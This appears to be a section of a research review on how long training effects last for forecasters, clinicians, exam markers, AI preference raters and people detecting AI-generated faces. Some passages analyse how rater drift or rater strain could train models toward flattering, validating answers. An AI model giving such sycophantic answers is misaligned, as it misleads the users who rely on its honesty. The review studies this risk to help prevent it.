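IARPA also sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The tournament measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

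*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a competing team that randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a 45-minute training module at the start of the season. The module taught them to begin with how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained and untrained forecasters over all four seasons of the tournament.

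| Season | Untrained, average score (people) | Trained, average score (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The improvement was statistically significant every time, and trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each season, about eight to ten months after the module. That is the longest-lasting benefit of such a short course in any of these studies. The results don't show that the training lasted four years, because the team revised the module every year and returning forecasters probably took the new version. Forecasters could also reopen the module during the season, so some may have refreshed their training.

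All forecasters could see their own scores and a leader board, so this feedback can't explain why the trained group did better. But it may have helped the benefit of training last. No group had the training without the feedback, so the tournament can't show how long the benefit would have lasted in a job where people never learn whether they were right.

The effect of practice is harder to assess. Trained forecasters did not make more forecasts in total than untrained ones, but they made more per question (1.58 against 1.35 in the first season and 4.27 against 1.90 in the third). Chang and colleagues found that this accounted for part of the training's effect in both seasons, though in the first it explained only about 0.02 of a difference of roughly 0.12 on a standardised score. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they adjusted for how often people updated their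 forecasts.

Updating a forecast may not count as practice, because revising it when the news changes usually improves the score even if the forecaster hasn't become more skilled.

Experience alone seems to have improved forecasts little. In the second season, untrained forecasters who had taken part before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third season, they did slightly worse than newcomers, scoring 0.36 against 0.33. This is discouraging for developers who hope their raters will improve just by doing the job, especially since the forecasters got feedback and most raters don't.

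The forecasters needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests to enter, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Typical raters may not benefit as much, but this selection doesn't explain the difference between randomly assigned groups.

Selection after people were assigned to groups could explain some of the benefit. Chang and colleagues included only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a season. The groups in the first season began with an average of 177 people, and the analysis kept 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 who had taken the module. If the groups were about equal at the start, the rule removed more trained people, and those who remained may have been keener. But Mellers and colleagues analysed almost everyone in the first season and still found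 a clear benefit, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

### What the reviews add

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training. They found only 12 articles, and no study followed people for more than 12 weeks. Eleven articles tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases. The games usually still had an effect at the last test.

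Other results were weaker. In a study by Lee and colleagues, a game and a slideshow each lost much of their effect within four weeks, and only people who received both kept their gains. Aczel and colleagues tried two kinds of training and found no effect on any single bias after four weeks, although one improved a combined score for four statistical errors.

Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that such training improves people's decisions in real life. They slightly misreport the racing study when they write that the training carried over to the case for about 19% of students, because 19% is the relative fall in bad decisions, from 72 to 59 in every 100 students. Their caution is still reasonable, since the racing study was the only one they found that tested real behaviour in a different setting, and it was not randomised.

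*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) drew on many more studies, with 54 randomised trials and 10,941 participants. The University of Queensland's press statement about the review, *Change my mind* (2025), reports that training on a range of biases helped students most, and stresses feedback on their judgements. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, describe the benefits of successful bias training as fairly modest in size and duration. The gains that lasted for months therefore seem to be among the better results, and a developer shouldn't expect them from every course.

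### Why these gains may have lasted longer

Some of the contrast with misinformation training may arise because Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group in their experiments, while Maertens and colleagues did. The forecasting results don't have this weakness, because the untrained forecasters worked through the same season.

The bias lessons were also longer, taking 30 to 90 minutes, while the misinformation videos lasted less than two minutes. But half of the people assigned to the first game played only one of its three levels, and Morewedge and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the others, straight after or eight weeks later. In the studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, playing for 60 minutes instead of 30 usually made little difference. A very short lesson may fade faster, but there is little evidence that a second half-hour makes the effect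 last longer.

Personal feedback probably made the initial effect larger, since the games worked better than the videos right after training in both experiments. The games were also longer and included practice, so feedback may not explain all of the difference. But feedback doesn't seem to be why the effect lasted, since people who watched the videos got no feedback and kept at least as large a share of their gains as people who played the games.

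The immediate test is a more plausible reason, since such a test also helped misinformation training last. Everyone in the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues took one, while the *Bad News* players whose gains faded quickly did not. The students in Paris apparently took no separate test after playing, but the practice problems in the game may have served the same purpose. To check this, researchers would have to give two groups the same bias training and test only one on the first day.

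Results from the first game count against the idea that the gains lasted only because people had memorised how to answer certain questions. The game taught three of the six kinds of confirmation-bias problem in the test. Straight after playing, people had improved about equally on the kinds they had been taught and the kinds they had not (0.78 and 0.79 standard deviations). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the others. If the gains had lasted because the test resembled the training, people should have kept more of their improvement on the taught kinds. The problems may have differed in other ways, so the larger lasting gain on the untaught kinds may not mean much in itself.

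Bias and forecasting training may also last longer because it teaches a few rules that apply to almost any problem, such as looking for another explanation or checking how often similar events happen, while *Bad News* teaches six specific techniques. No experiment has compared the two approaches directly, but a rater course could try teaching general rules, such as asking of every answer whether the model would have given the same advice to a user who held the opposite view.

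## Drift among professional raters

Clinicians who score patients and examiners who mark exams are probably the closest match to AI raters among the people whose skills researchers have retested. Unlike the students and volunteer forecasters who took bias training, they judge for a living. They learn a written standard, apply it to one case after another and usually get little feedback on individual scores. Many also work alongside colleagues who took the same training, so their standards can shift together.

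### Clinicians recertified over three years

In Ontario, about 120 children's mental health organisations use the Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale (CAFAS) to record how badly a child's problems affect daily life. A clinician gives the child 0, 10, 20 or 30 points on each of eight subscales, such as self-harm or behaviour towards others, and adds them up. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) followed clinicians who had learned the scale in a two-day workshop. The clinicians had discussed six practice cases, then scored ten written cases on their own, and passed if they made no more than two errors on any subscale. They scored ten more cases after one year and again after three.

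The table shows how closely the raters' scores correlated with the scores that the scale's author and a psychiatrist had agreed on. The main group had been trained by a team from a Toronto hospital, and the other group by colleagues in their own organisations.

| | Hospital team: start | 1 year | 3 years | Colleagues: start | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 315 | 315 | 193 | 140 | 71 | 32 |
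| Total score | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| Behaviour | 0.953 | 0.885 | 0.945 | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.947 |
| Mood | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.890 |
| Self-harm | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.953 |
| Thinking problems | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.980 |
| School | 0.956 | 0.971 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.989 | 0.960 |

The total score barely changed over three years, although the main group's small decline was statistically significant. The largest change was on the behaviour subscale, where the correlation dropped to 0.885 after a year and then recovered. Forgetting doesn't usually reverse with time, so something else probably contributed. The one-year cases may have included some unusually hard judgements about behaviour. That would also explain why the group trained by colleagues dipped on the same subscale in the same year, and why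 both groups did best on mood at one year. Alternatively, the one-year exercise may have retaught people what they had forgotten. Barwick and colleagues ran many statistical tests and warn that the changes over time may be spurious.

They conclude that the results give some support to recertifying every three years instead of every year, and report moving to every two years. But few of these clinicians can have gone three years without practice. Everyone in the main group and about half of the other group did the one-year exercise, Ontario expected them all to recertify annually, and many presumably used the scale at work. The study therefore shows that people who keep practising and recertifying can stay close to the standard, but not what happens to people who do neither.

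The main group also seems to have been unusually diligent. All 315 completed the one-year exercise, compared with 61% of the certified clinicians outside the study. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so the researchers probably either chose people who had already recertified or followed up with participants more persistently than usual. By the third year, 122 of the 315 had dropped out.

As with the language models that graded essays, the correlations don't show whether someone is harsher or more lenient overall. The pass rule would catch a clinician who had become much harsher, but Barwick and colleagues report only the later correlations, not how many people would still have passed. Written cases are also easier to score than real ones. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier study of the scale in which reliability was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for real case data.

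Nobody tested the clinicians before the workshop, so we cannot calculate how much of their training gain they kept. Some of their skill may not have come from the workshop. Davis (2014) found that raters of a speaking test were about as consistent as working examiners before they had any training or had seen the scoring guide, perhaps because their first session included example responses.

### A training session with uncertain benefits

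A small study of hemifacial spasm, a condition that makes the muscles on one side of the face contract, is less reassuring. In *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), six specialists rated videos of 45 patients on five scales. They then simplified the wording of the scales, rated five other patients and discussed their scores until they agreed. After that, they rated the original 45 again.

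Agreement rose on every scale, from a range of 0.41–0.65 before the training to 0.53–0.71 afterwards. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two rounds overlapped for each scale, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the training had not significantly improved agreement and that future studies could leave it out.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Two results can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, and with only six raters the study could easily have missed a useful gain. Still, it isn't clear that the training caused the rise, since the scales had new wording by then.

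The specialists who were harsh in the first round also tended to be harsh in the second, though the differences between them had shrunk. The two rounds were 138 to 184 days apart, and the training took place between them, so the specialists had less time than this to forget it. Lee and colleagues checked whether those who waited longer after the training had returned further towards their old habits. They found a trend in that direction on all five scales, but it was not significant.

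Some of the contrast with CAFAS comes from the statistics. Lee and colleagues measured absolute agreement, which falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another. The CAFAS study used a correlation, which consistent harshness would not have lowered. The CAFAS clinicians also had to pass a test before they could use the scale, while the specialists had only one discussion of five patients.

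### How clinical trials choose an interval

Clinical trials often depend on raters who score symptoms over months or years. If they become more lenient during the trial, patients may seem to improve when they haven't. Trial teams therefore plan regular checks, at intervals that vary a good deal.

Johnson, Murray and colleagues plan to compare interviewers' ratings of randomly chosen recordings every month and to retrain interviewers only if their ratings have drifted (*A randomized controlled trial to compare the effects of time-restricted eating*, 2024). For a trial of therapy for people with psychosis and post-traumatic stress, Peters, Hardy and colleagues describe having a coordinator also rate each assessor's interviews until the two agree more than 80% of the time, and repeating this every four to six months (*Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour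 therapy for psychosis*, 2022). In trials for muscle and nerve diseases, some teams retrain quarterly and others yearly, according to *Consensus Guidelines for Improving Quality of Assessment and Training for Neuromuscular Diseases* (Duong, Krosschell and colleagues, 2021).

These intervals seem to come from custom and experience. Neither trial plan cites evidence for its timing, and Duong and colleagues write that they have no empirical data to support their recommendations, because the results of such training are often proprietary. Their guidelines draw on the experience of 14 physical therapists, who had trained evaluators for an average of 18 years. Duong and colleagues also disclose that they work as trainers and advisers on many such trials, which gives them an interest in recommending more training. A developer that copies a quarterly schedule from clinical trials would therefore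 be following custom, though the schedule may be sensible.

Some of their advice depends less on a fixed schedule. They would consider retraining an inexperienced evaluator who finished the course three months ago and hasn't assessed a patient since. They also want retraining to build on what evaluators already know, for example by going over common errors, rather than repeat the original lectures. Handing out the manual again is unlikely to be enough. In one study they cite, none of the evaluators read the manual they were given, and only those who attended training went through it in detail.

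Monthly checks can spare raters retraining they don't need, but they can miss drift if the standard drifts too. The psychosis trial compares assessors' ratings with the coordinator's. If the coordinator and assessors discuss cases and gradually become more lenient together, they can still agree more than 80% of the time. The CAFAS exercises avoid this problem because the expert scores for each case stay fixed.

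### Exam markers

Exam boards have studied severity in much larger groups. Training doesn't make all raters equally severe. Eckes lists several studies, including one by Lumley and McNamara from 1995, in which some raters remained harsher than others after specific training. In another group of raters, the differences in severity persisted for three years. McNamara later advised trainers to make each rater consistent, accept that some are harsher than others, and correct for the differences statistically.

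Correcting for a rater's severity works best if that severity stays constant, and for many raters it doesn't. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the markers of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014 and reports that individual markers' severity and consistency changed enough to make predictions from one exam to the next difficult. The group became more stable when most of its members stayed and less stable when many newcomers arrived. An AI developer that corrects for each rater's severity should therefore keep measuring it, especially after hiring many people at once.

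Accuracy after a break is better evidence of forgetting than changes in severity, which don't show that markers have forgotten anything. *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018) examined this for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. A later analysis of essays from the GRE and TOEFL, an English test, found that raters became less accurate the more days passed between scoring sessions. This was true of both the calibration essays they scored before a session and the essays with known scores mixed into their ordinary work. The finding is close to what an AI developer would want to know, because the raters were trained and doing their usual job. It also suggests that a short calibration exercise before work may not fully undo the effect of a break.

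A break from scoring is different from time since training, though. A rater who took the course two years ago but worked yesterday has had a very short break. The result therefore applies more to part-time raters and people who move between projects than to full-time staff.

Research on rater training has mostly looked at short-term effects, as *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (2020) points out. *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), for example, found that among unusually harsh and unusually lenient raters of spoken language, a brief online session greatly reduced the influence of their backgrounds and attitudes on their scores. The paper claims this benefit only "in the short run".

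Drift may also be too small to matter much. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that markers became slightly harsher on short English answers, while on essays they became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. The company sells test scoring, so it has a reason to publicise a reassuring result, but the finding is plausible. The effect may have been small partly because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. An AI developer can't count on this if its raters all become more tolerant of the same fault, such as flattery.

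### Raters who drift together

Exam raters sometimes shift in the same direction. *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* (Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, 2024) analysed a Finnish speaking exam from 2009 to 2019, with 104 raters and 59,899 candidates. The raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. The lead examiner, the group's habits and whether raters trained and worked on site or remotely could all influence the ratings. The people who run an AI rating project could presumably influence raters in a similar way, for instance by how they answer questions about borderline cases.

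Comparing raters with one another won't reveal a shift they share, and their agreement can even rise as their judgement gets worse. Suppose two raters see the same 100 mildly flattering answers, and their misses are unrelated. In January each catches the flattery in 70 answers. They both catch it in about 49 and both miss it in about 9, so they agree on about 58. By June they have become used to flattery, and each catches it in only 10. They both catch it in about 1 and both miss it in about 81, so they agree on about 82.

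Statistics that correct for chance agreement would help in this example, because the raters agree mainly by missing nearly everything. These statistics wouldn't help if both raters had adopted the same new rule, such as ignoring flattery whenever the facts are right, because the raters would then agree almost perfectly for a reason other than chance.

Hiring more raters solves only part of the problem. In the hemifacial spasm study, the least reliable scale had a reliability of 0.41 for a single rater before training but 0.80 for the average of all six, because one person's harshness partly offset another's leniency. If all six had become more lenient by the same amount, their average would have shifted by that amount too.

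Exam boards can detect a shared shift by having people score old papers again. The papers haven't changed, so if scorers as a group give them different marks, the scoring has changed. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes this method for a statewide reading and writing test. Scorers rescored the first year's test so that the researchers could adjust for changes in severity before comparing it with the second year's.

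An AI developer could do the same by mixing some of the answers raters scored in January into their work in June. Unlike seeded items, these answers don't need an agreed verdict, so the method is useful for qualities such as tone, on which experts may disagree. However, this method can detect only changes in rating. Raters who were too fond of flattery in both January and June would look stable.

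### What is known about AI preference raters

The best measurements of people who rate AI output cover how consistent they are, not how time since training affects them. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose work on removing inconsistent annotators was mentioned earlier, studied two public data sets in which the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

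In PRISM, where people scored answers from AI models, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right for the whole group only if a minority of fairly consistent people supplied most of the pairs, so the 56.4% figure probably rests on very few pairs per person.

In PluriHarms, where people judged how harmful a prompt was, the share was 35.7%. This overstates the problem, because the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

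Much of this inconsistency has little to do with fading skill. One PRISM annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference to report. Retraining wouldn't fix that, and the developer would do better to stop asking questions on which raters have no preference.

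The PluriHarms results suggest that inconsistent raters can tilt the data in one direction. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. The less consistent annotators may have been more permissive, but careless answers could produce a similar gap. Someone who picks numbers at random will average about 50, which lowers the average for any prompt that careful raters score well above 50. Annotators' backgrounds, politics and personalities explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, so a developer would have to repeat items to find them.

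Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeated items can't reveal when an annotator applies the wrong standard every time. They also didn't compare annotators by how long ago they had been trained, so none of their figures measures how fast training wears off.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. A rater's "state" here means things such as mood and attention during the work. The paper proposes a way to test the hypothesis but doesn't measure any raters. There is good evidence of such strain among content moderators, but much less among people who compare model answers, and none yet that strain changes which answers these raters choose.

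The paper's arithmetic is useful even if this hypothesis turns out to be wrong. Let p₀ be the usual probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, f the share of judgements made in an altered state, and δ the change in preference in that state. The overall probability is then

p = p₀ + fδ

The number of raters doesn't affect how far the data shift. If raters in the altered state make 20% of the judgements and choose the validating answer 15 percentage points more often, the data shift by three percentage points, whether there are a hundred raters or ten thousand. The same would be true if those raters had forgotten their training on flattery.

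Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In an example from the paper, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation for AI raters.

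A three-point shift could grow during training. If the reward model fits the data exactly, raising the preference for the validating answer from 50% to 53% increases its reward by about 0.12 relative to the other answer. The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. With an ideal optimiser and an illustrative penalty strength of 0.1, the shift would multiply the odds of the validating answer over the other by about 3.3. Real training is messier, and the effect could be much smaller.

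The paper's most direct prediction is that the more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer validating answers. Testing this requires records of what each rater has read and chosen, which developers and their contractors rarely publish. If those records included training dates, researchers could also use them to check whether raters' choices change in the months after a course.

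## Training to spot AI-generated faces

AI-generated faces change whenever a new image generator comes out, so people who have learned to spot them can get worse at it without forgetting anything. This makes face detection a useful case for distinguishing forgetting from training that has gone out of date.

Most of the studies use faces from StyleGAN2, released in 2020, or its successor StyleGAN3. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Newer generators, mostly diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion or image tools built into chatbots, make pictures from written descriptions.

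### Five minutes of training

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people, including 283 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Some participants first took about five minutes of training, in which they looked at StyleGAN3 faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and practised on ten faces with feedback. The trained and untrained groups were different people, and neither was tested again later.

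In one experiment, people judged single faces as real or not.

| Group | People | Fakes detected | d' | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, untrained | 61 | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Typical, trained | 70 | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 63 | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 76 | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Typical observers were still only guessing after the training, even though they caught 51% of fakes instead of 31%. Their sensitivity (d') was not significantly different from zero and their criterion (C) was neutral, so they also called about half of the real faces fake.

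Typical observers still improved with training, because untrained people did worse than chance. Their d' was negative, which means they called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. AI faces tend to look average and familiar, and people take this as a sign of a real person. The training may have stopped typical observers from relying on this misleading cue without giving them a reliable one.

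Trained super-recognisers caught more fakes without becoming more suspicious of real faces. Their averages imply that they wrongly rejected about 37% of real faces with or without training. In another experiment, participants saw a real face and a fake one side by side, so a tendency to call faces fake couldn't help them. Super-recognisers picked the fake 64% of the time with training and 54% without it. Typical observers picked it 48% of the time with training and 42% without it.

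### Rejecting real faces

Other courses have made people more suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), 184 people judged 32 faces. Halfway through, 95 of them learned to examine a face region by region and look for flaws, while the others had a coffee break. The trained group's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.1%, and the other group's rose by 0.2 percentage points. Afterwards, the trained group was 2.8 points ahead, which could be chance (p = 0.08).

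After training, people caught 79% of fakes, up from 57%, but their accuracy on real faces fell from 78% to 63%. From these averages, d', which measures how well people tell real faces from fake ones, rose only from about 0.94 to 1.15. C, which measures reluctance to call a face fake, fell from 0.30 to −0.24. Most of the change was therefore a greater readiness to call faces fake.

The training did seem to make people better at spotting GAN faces. Detection of these rose from 25% to 63% and d' rose from about 0.1 to 0.7, so added suspicion can't explain the whole gain. Detection of diffusion faces rose from 89% to 95%, but d' stayed at about 2.0, so people may have caught the extra ones by calling more faces fake. There were only four faces of each kind before the training and four after, and people already caught nearly all the diffusion faces, which left little room to improve.

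*A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of training with 237 people. One group saw common flaws in synthetic faces, another saw real faces alongside a synthetic face that shared their features, and a third got both lessons. Everyone took a test before the training, after one session and after a second. All three tests took place in a single sitting, so the study can't show how long the effects of training last.

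On average, detection of fakes rose from 52% to 71% after one session and was 70% after two. Accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59% and then 57%. The second session lowered accuracy on real faces mainly in the group that saw only flaws, from 59% to 54%. Chen and colleagues think this group became biased because its lessons included no real faces, a problem much like the one with *Bad News*.

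Training with few real examples can still help people recognise real images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because the analysts got better at recognising real images. The instructor warned them not to rely too much on any single clue, which may have helped. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The analysts also took the second test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

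### Two weeks to five months later

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) measured forgetting more directly. The 1,112 people analysed had seen one of five short lessons or none, then judged AI-generated and real images of many kinds, not just faces. Two weeks later, 764 of them judged a different set from the same collection. The researchers had split the collection at random and varied which set people saw first, so newer or harder images can't explain a decline.

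The untrained group caught 61.3% of fakes in the first test. The group given a list of common errors caught 7.5 percentage points more, and the group given the same list with example pictures caught 13.0 points more. Two weeks later, these leads had shrunk to 4.5 and 4.9 points, about 61% and 38% of their original size, and neither was still statistically significant. If scores varied as much as in the first test, the 95% confidence interval for the illustrated list's remaining lead runs from about zero to 10 points, so much of its effect may have lasted.

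Everyone in this study took a test right after the lesson. Such a test seemed to help misinformation training last, but the illustrated list still lost most of its measured effect.

*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham, 2024) found a longer-lasting effect, and Gray and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effects of training can last at least 20 days. The paper reports four preregistered experiments with 661 people and StyleGAN2 faces. The lesson, called DISCERN-AI, explains which impressions are misleading and which are useful, and teaches with examples. In two of the experiments, people completed either a shortened version of the lesson or an unrelated task, then took a test and, 20 days later, another.

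Untrained people did worse than chance, while trained people did better than chance in both tests. The trained group must therefore have kept enough of their gain to stay above chance, but the results don't show what share of it remained. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the later test was a surprise, so people had no reason to revise for it. The university also reports that the training raised detection of fakes and reduced false alarms, which suggests that people became more skilled and not just more suspicious.

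DISCERN-AI may have lasted better than the illustrated list because it covered one kind of picture from one generator. Geissler and colleagues taught five broad types of error and tested people on pictures ranging from portraits to invented news scenes. Narrow lessons also seemed to last longer in the misinformation experiments.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It trained people to recognise faces from five generators in an experiment with 524 participants. Five months later, 342 of them returned, and accuracy had not fallen significantly. The third who didn't return may have forgotten more, and seeing AI images in daily life may have given the others some practice. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that people always forget this kind of training within weeks.

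### When the generator changes

Guo and colleagues also recorded which flaws appeared in 100 faces from each generator. The table shows how common five of them were.

| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | GRAM-HD (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Hair merging with skin | 20–50% | over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
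| Hair too smooth | none | none | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% |
| Skin too smooth | none | none | none | over 50% | 1–20% |
| Odd skin patterns | 1–20% | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none |

A different person labelled each generator's faces, so small differences between generators may reflect the labellers, although one researcher checked all the labels. The large differences show how training can stop helping when the generator changes. Someone who learned to look for a middle tooth in StyleGAN3 faces could remember this perfectly and still find none in the GPT-5 faces.

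An old lesson can even become harmful when people apply it to faces from a newer generator. People trained with DISCERN-AI learn to ignore smooth skin. This makes sense for StyleGAN2, since Guo and colleagues found no overly smooth skin in its faces, but they found it in more than half of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces. If overly smooth skin is rarer in real photographs, trainees will disregard a good clue, and they will do so more often if they remember the lesson well.

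Research on passport photos that blend two people's faces comes close to testing how fixing a flaw affects training. Gray and colleagues describe one study in which training helped people spot blended photos that still had blurred hair and jawlines. In another, the researchers removed such flaws and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin, and the training had no effect. The studies differed in both the photos and the signs they taught, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the flaws.

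People may not notice when the signs they use to spot AI-generated faces become outdated. In *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, Gilbert (2026) reports research in which people were confident they could spot AI faces but relied on outdated signs. A developer therefore shouldn't wait for raters to ask for new training.

Fake faces from newer generators aren't always harder to spot, as Guo and colleagues found. In the study by Rehman and colleagues, people caught far more diffusion fakes than GAN fakes. But Gray and colleagues expect faces to become more realistic as GANs improve, and *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes a study in which people were better at spotting fakes from older generators than from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. A new generator can remove some flaws and introduce others, as the table shows for smooth hair.

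### How far a lesson carries over

No published study seems to have trained people on one generator and tested them on a later one. Chen and colleagues did the reverse. They trained people only on StyleGAN3 faces, then tested them on faces from both StyleGAN3 and the older StyleGAN2. Their averages imply these changes after one training session.

| Faces | Fakes detected before | Fakes detected after | d' before | d' after |
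|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 (used in training) | 68% | 84% | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| StyleGAN2 (not used) | 36% | 59% | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The improvement seems to have carried over almost completely to StyleGAN2 faces, since sensitivity rose by about 0.45 for StyleGAN2 and 0.40 for StyleGAN3. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skill did not carry over properly, because people remained much worse at spotting StyleGAN2 faces, but people had also been much worse at spotting them before training. The study had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of both gains. The two generators also belong to the same family, and the training may carry over less well to faces from a diffusion model.

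*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) warns that clues from older GANs may not work on newer image models. Research on text also leaves open whether detection skills survive a change of model. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) instead examines whether Czech speakers can learn to recognise AI writing from immediate feedback.

Guo and colleagues compared lessons about particular generators with a general lesson, and the specific ones usually produced somewhat larger gains. This suggests that a specific lesson may work better now, though its effect may fade sooner. The comparison doesn't test whether it fades sooner, because the general lesson drew on flaws from the same five generators. A fair test would use faces from a sixth generator that neither kind of lesson covered.

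Researchers could separate forgetting from obsolescence by giving the same course to two groups, one now and the other in six months, when a newer generator is available. In an invented example, the course at first raises d' by 0.60. Six months later, the first group still has a gain of 0.45 on fresh faces from the old generator, so it has lost a quarter of the benefit to forgetting. The second group, which has just finished the course, gains only 0.20 on faces from the new generator. That is two-thirds less than the original gain, even though this group has had no time to forget. Untrained people would also have to judge both sets of faces, so that researchers don't mistake a difference in difficulty for an effect of training.

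### General impressions instead of flaws

If lessons about flaws stop working over time, it might be better to teach something more general. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues trained people to attend to their overall impressions of a face, without telling them how to use those impressions. All 45 participants improved on faces they hadn't seen before, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Results from a separate group that took the test twice showed that practice alone didn't explain the gain.

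Dawel and colleagues argue, plausibly, that this approach may stay useful longer than looking for flaws. As Scientific American explains, generators build faces from patterns shared across millions of images, so their faces tend to look a little too balanced and conventional. A developer can fix flaws such as odd teeth without changing that tendency. But the training used StyleGAN faces, and Dawel says in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that her team has yet to find out whether it works on other AI faces. The team is also working on making the benefits last.

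Clues based on general impressions can also become outdated. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) used ChatGPT-4o to make faces that resembled poor webcam photographs. She concludes that the typical look of AI faces is not enough to explain why people mistake them for real ones. DISCERN-AI teaches that a polished image is more likely to be AI-generated, but that clue would be of little use against faces like Gauthier's.

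*MIRROR* (2026) tested 50 people on images from 27 generators and reports that ordinary users already relied more on stable expectations about the real world than on the flaws of particular generators. That finding doesn't show what a course can improve. When Geissler and colleagues only explained how image generators work, people did not become significantly better at spotting fakes, so a general lesson probably still has to tell people what to look for.

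AI-generated faces could eventually become impossible to distinguish from photographs, but a false statement in an AI answer remains false however well the model writes it. Checking whether a cited paper supports a claim should therefore stay useful for longer than looking for the clumsy wording that revealed an older model's mistakes. No one seems to have tested this with raters, but a course could keep teaching such checks and replace its examples of typical faults with each model release.

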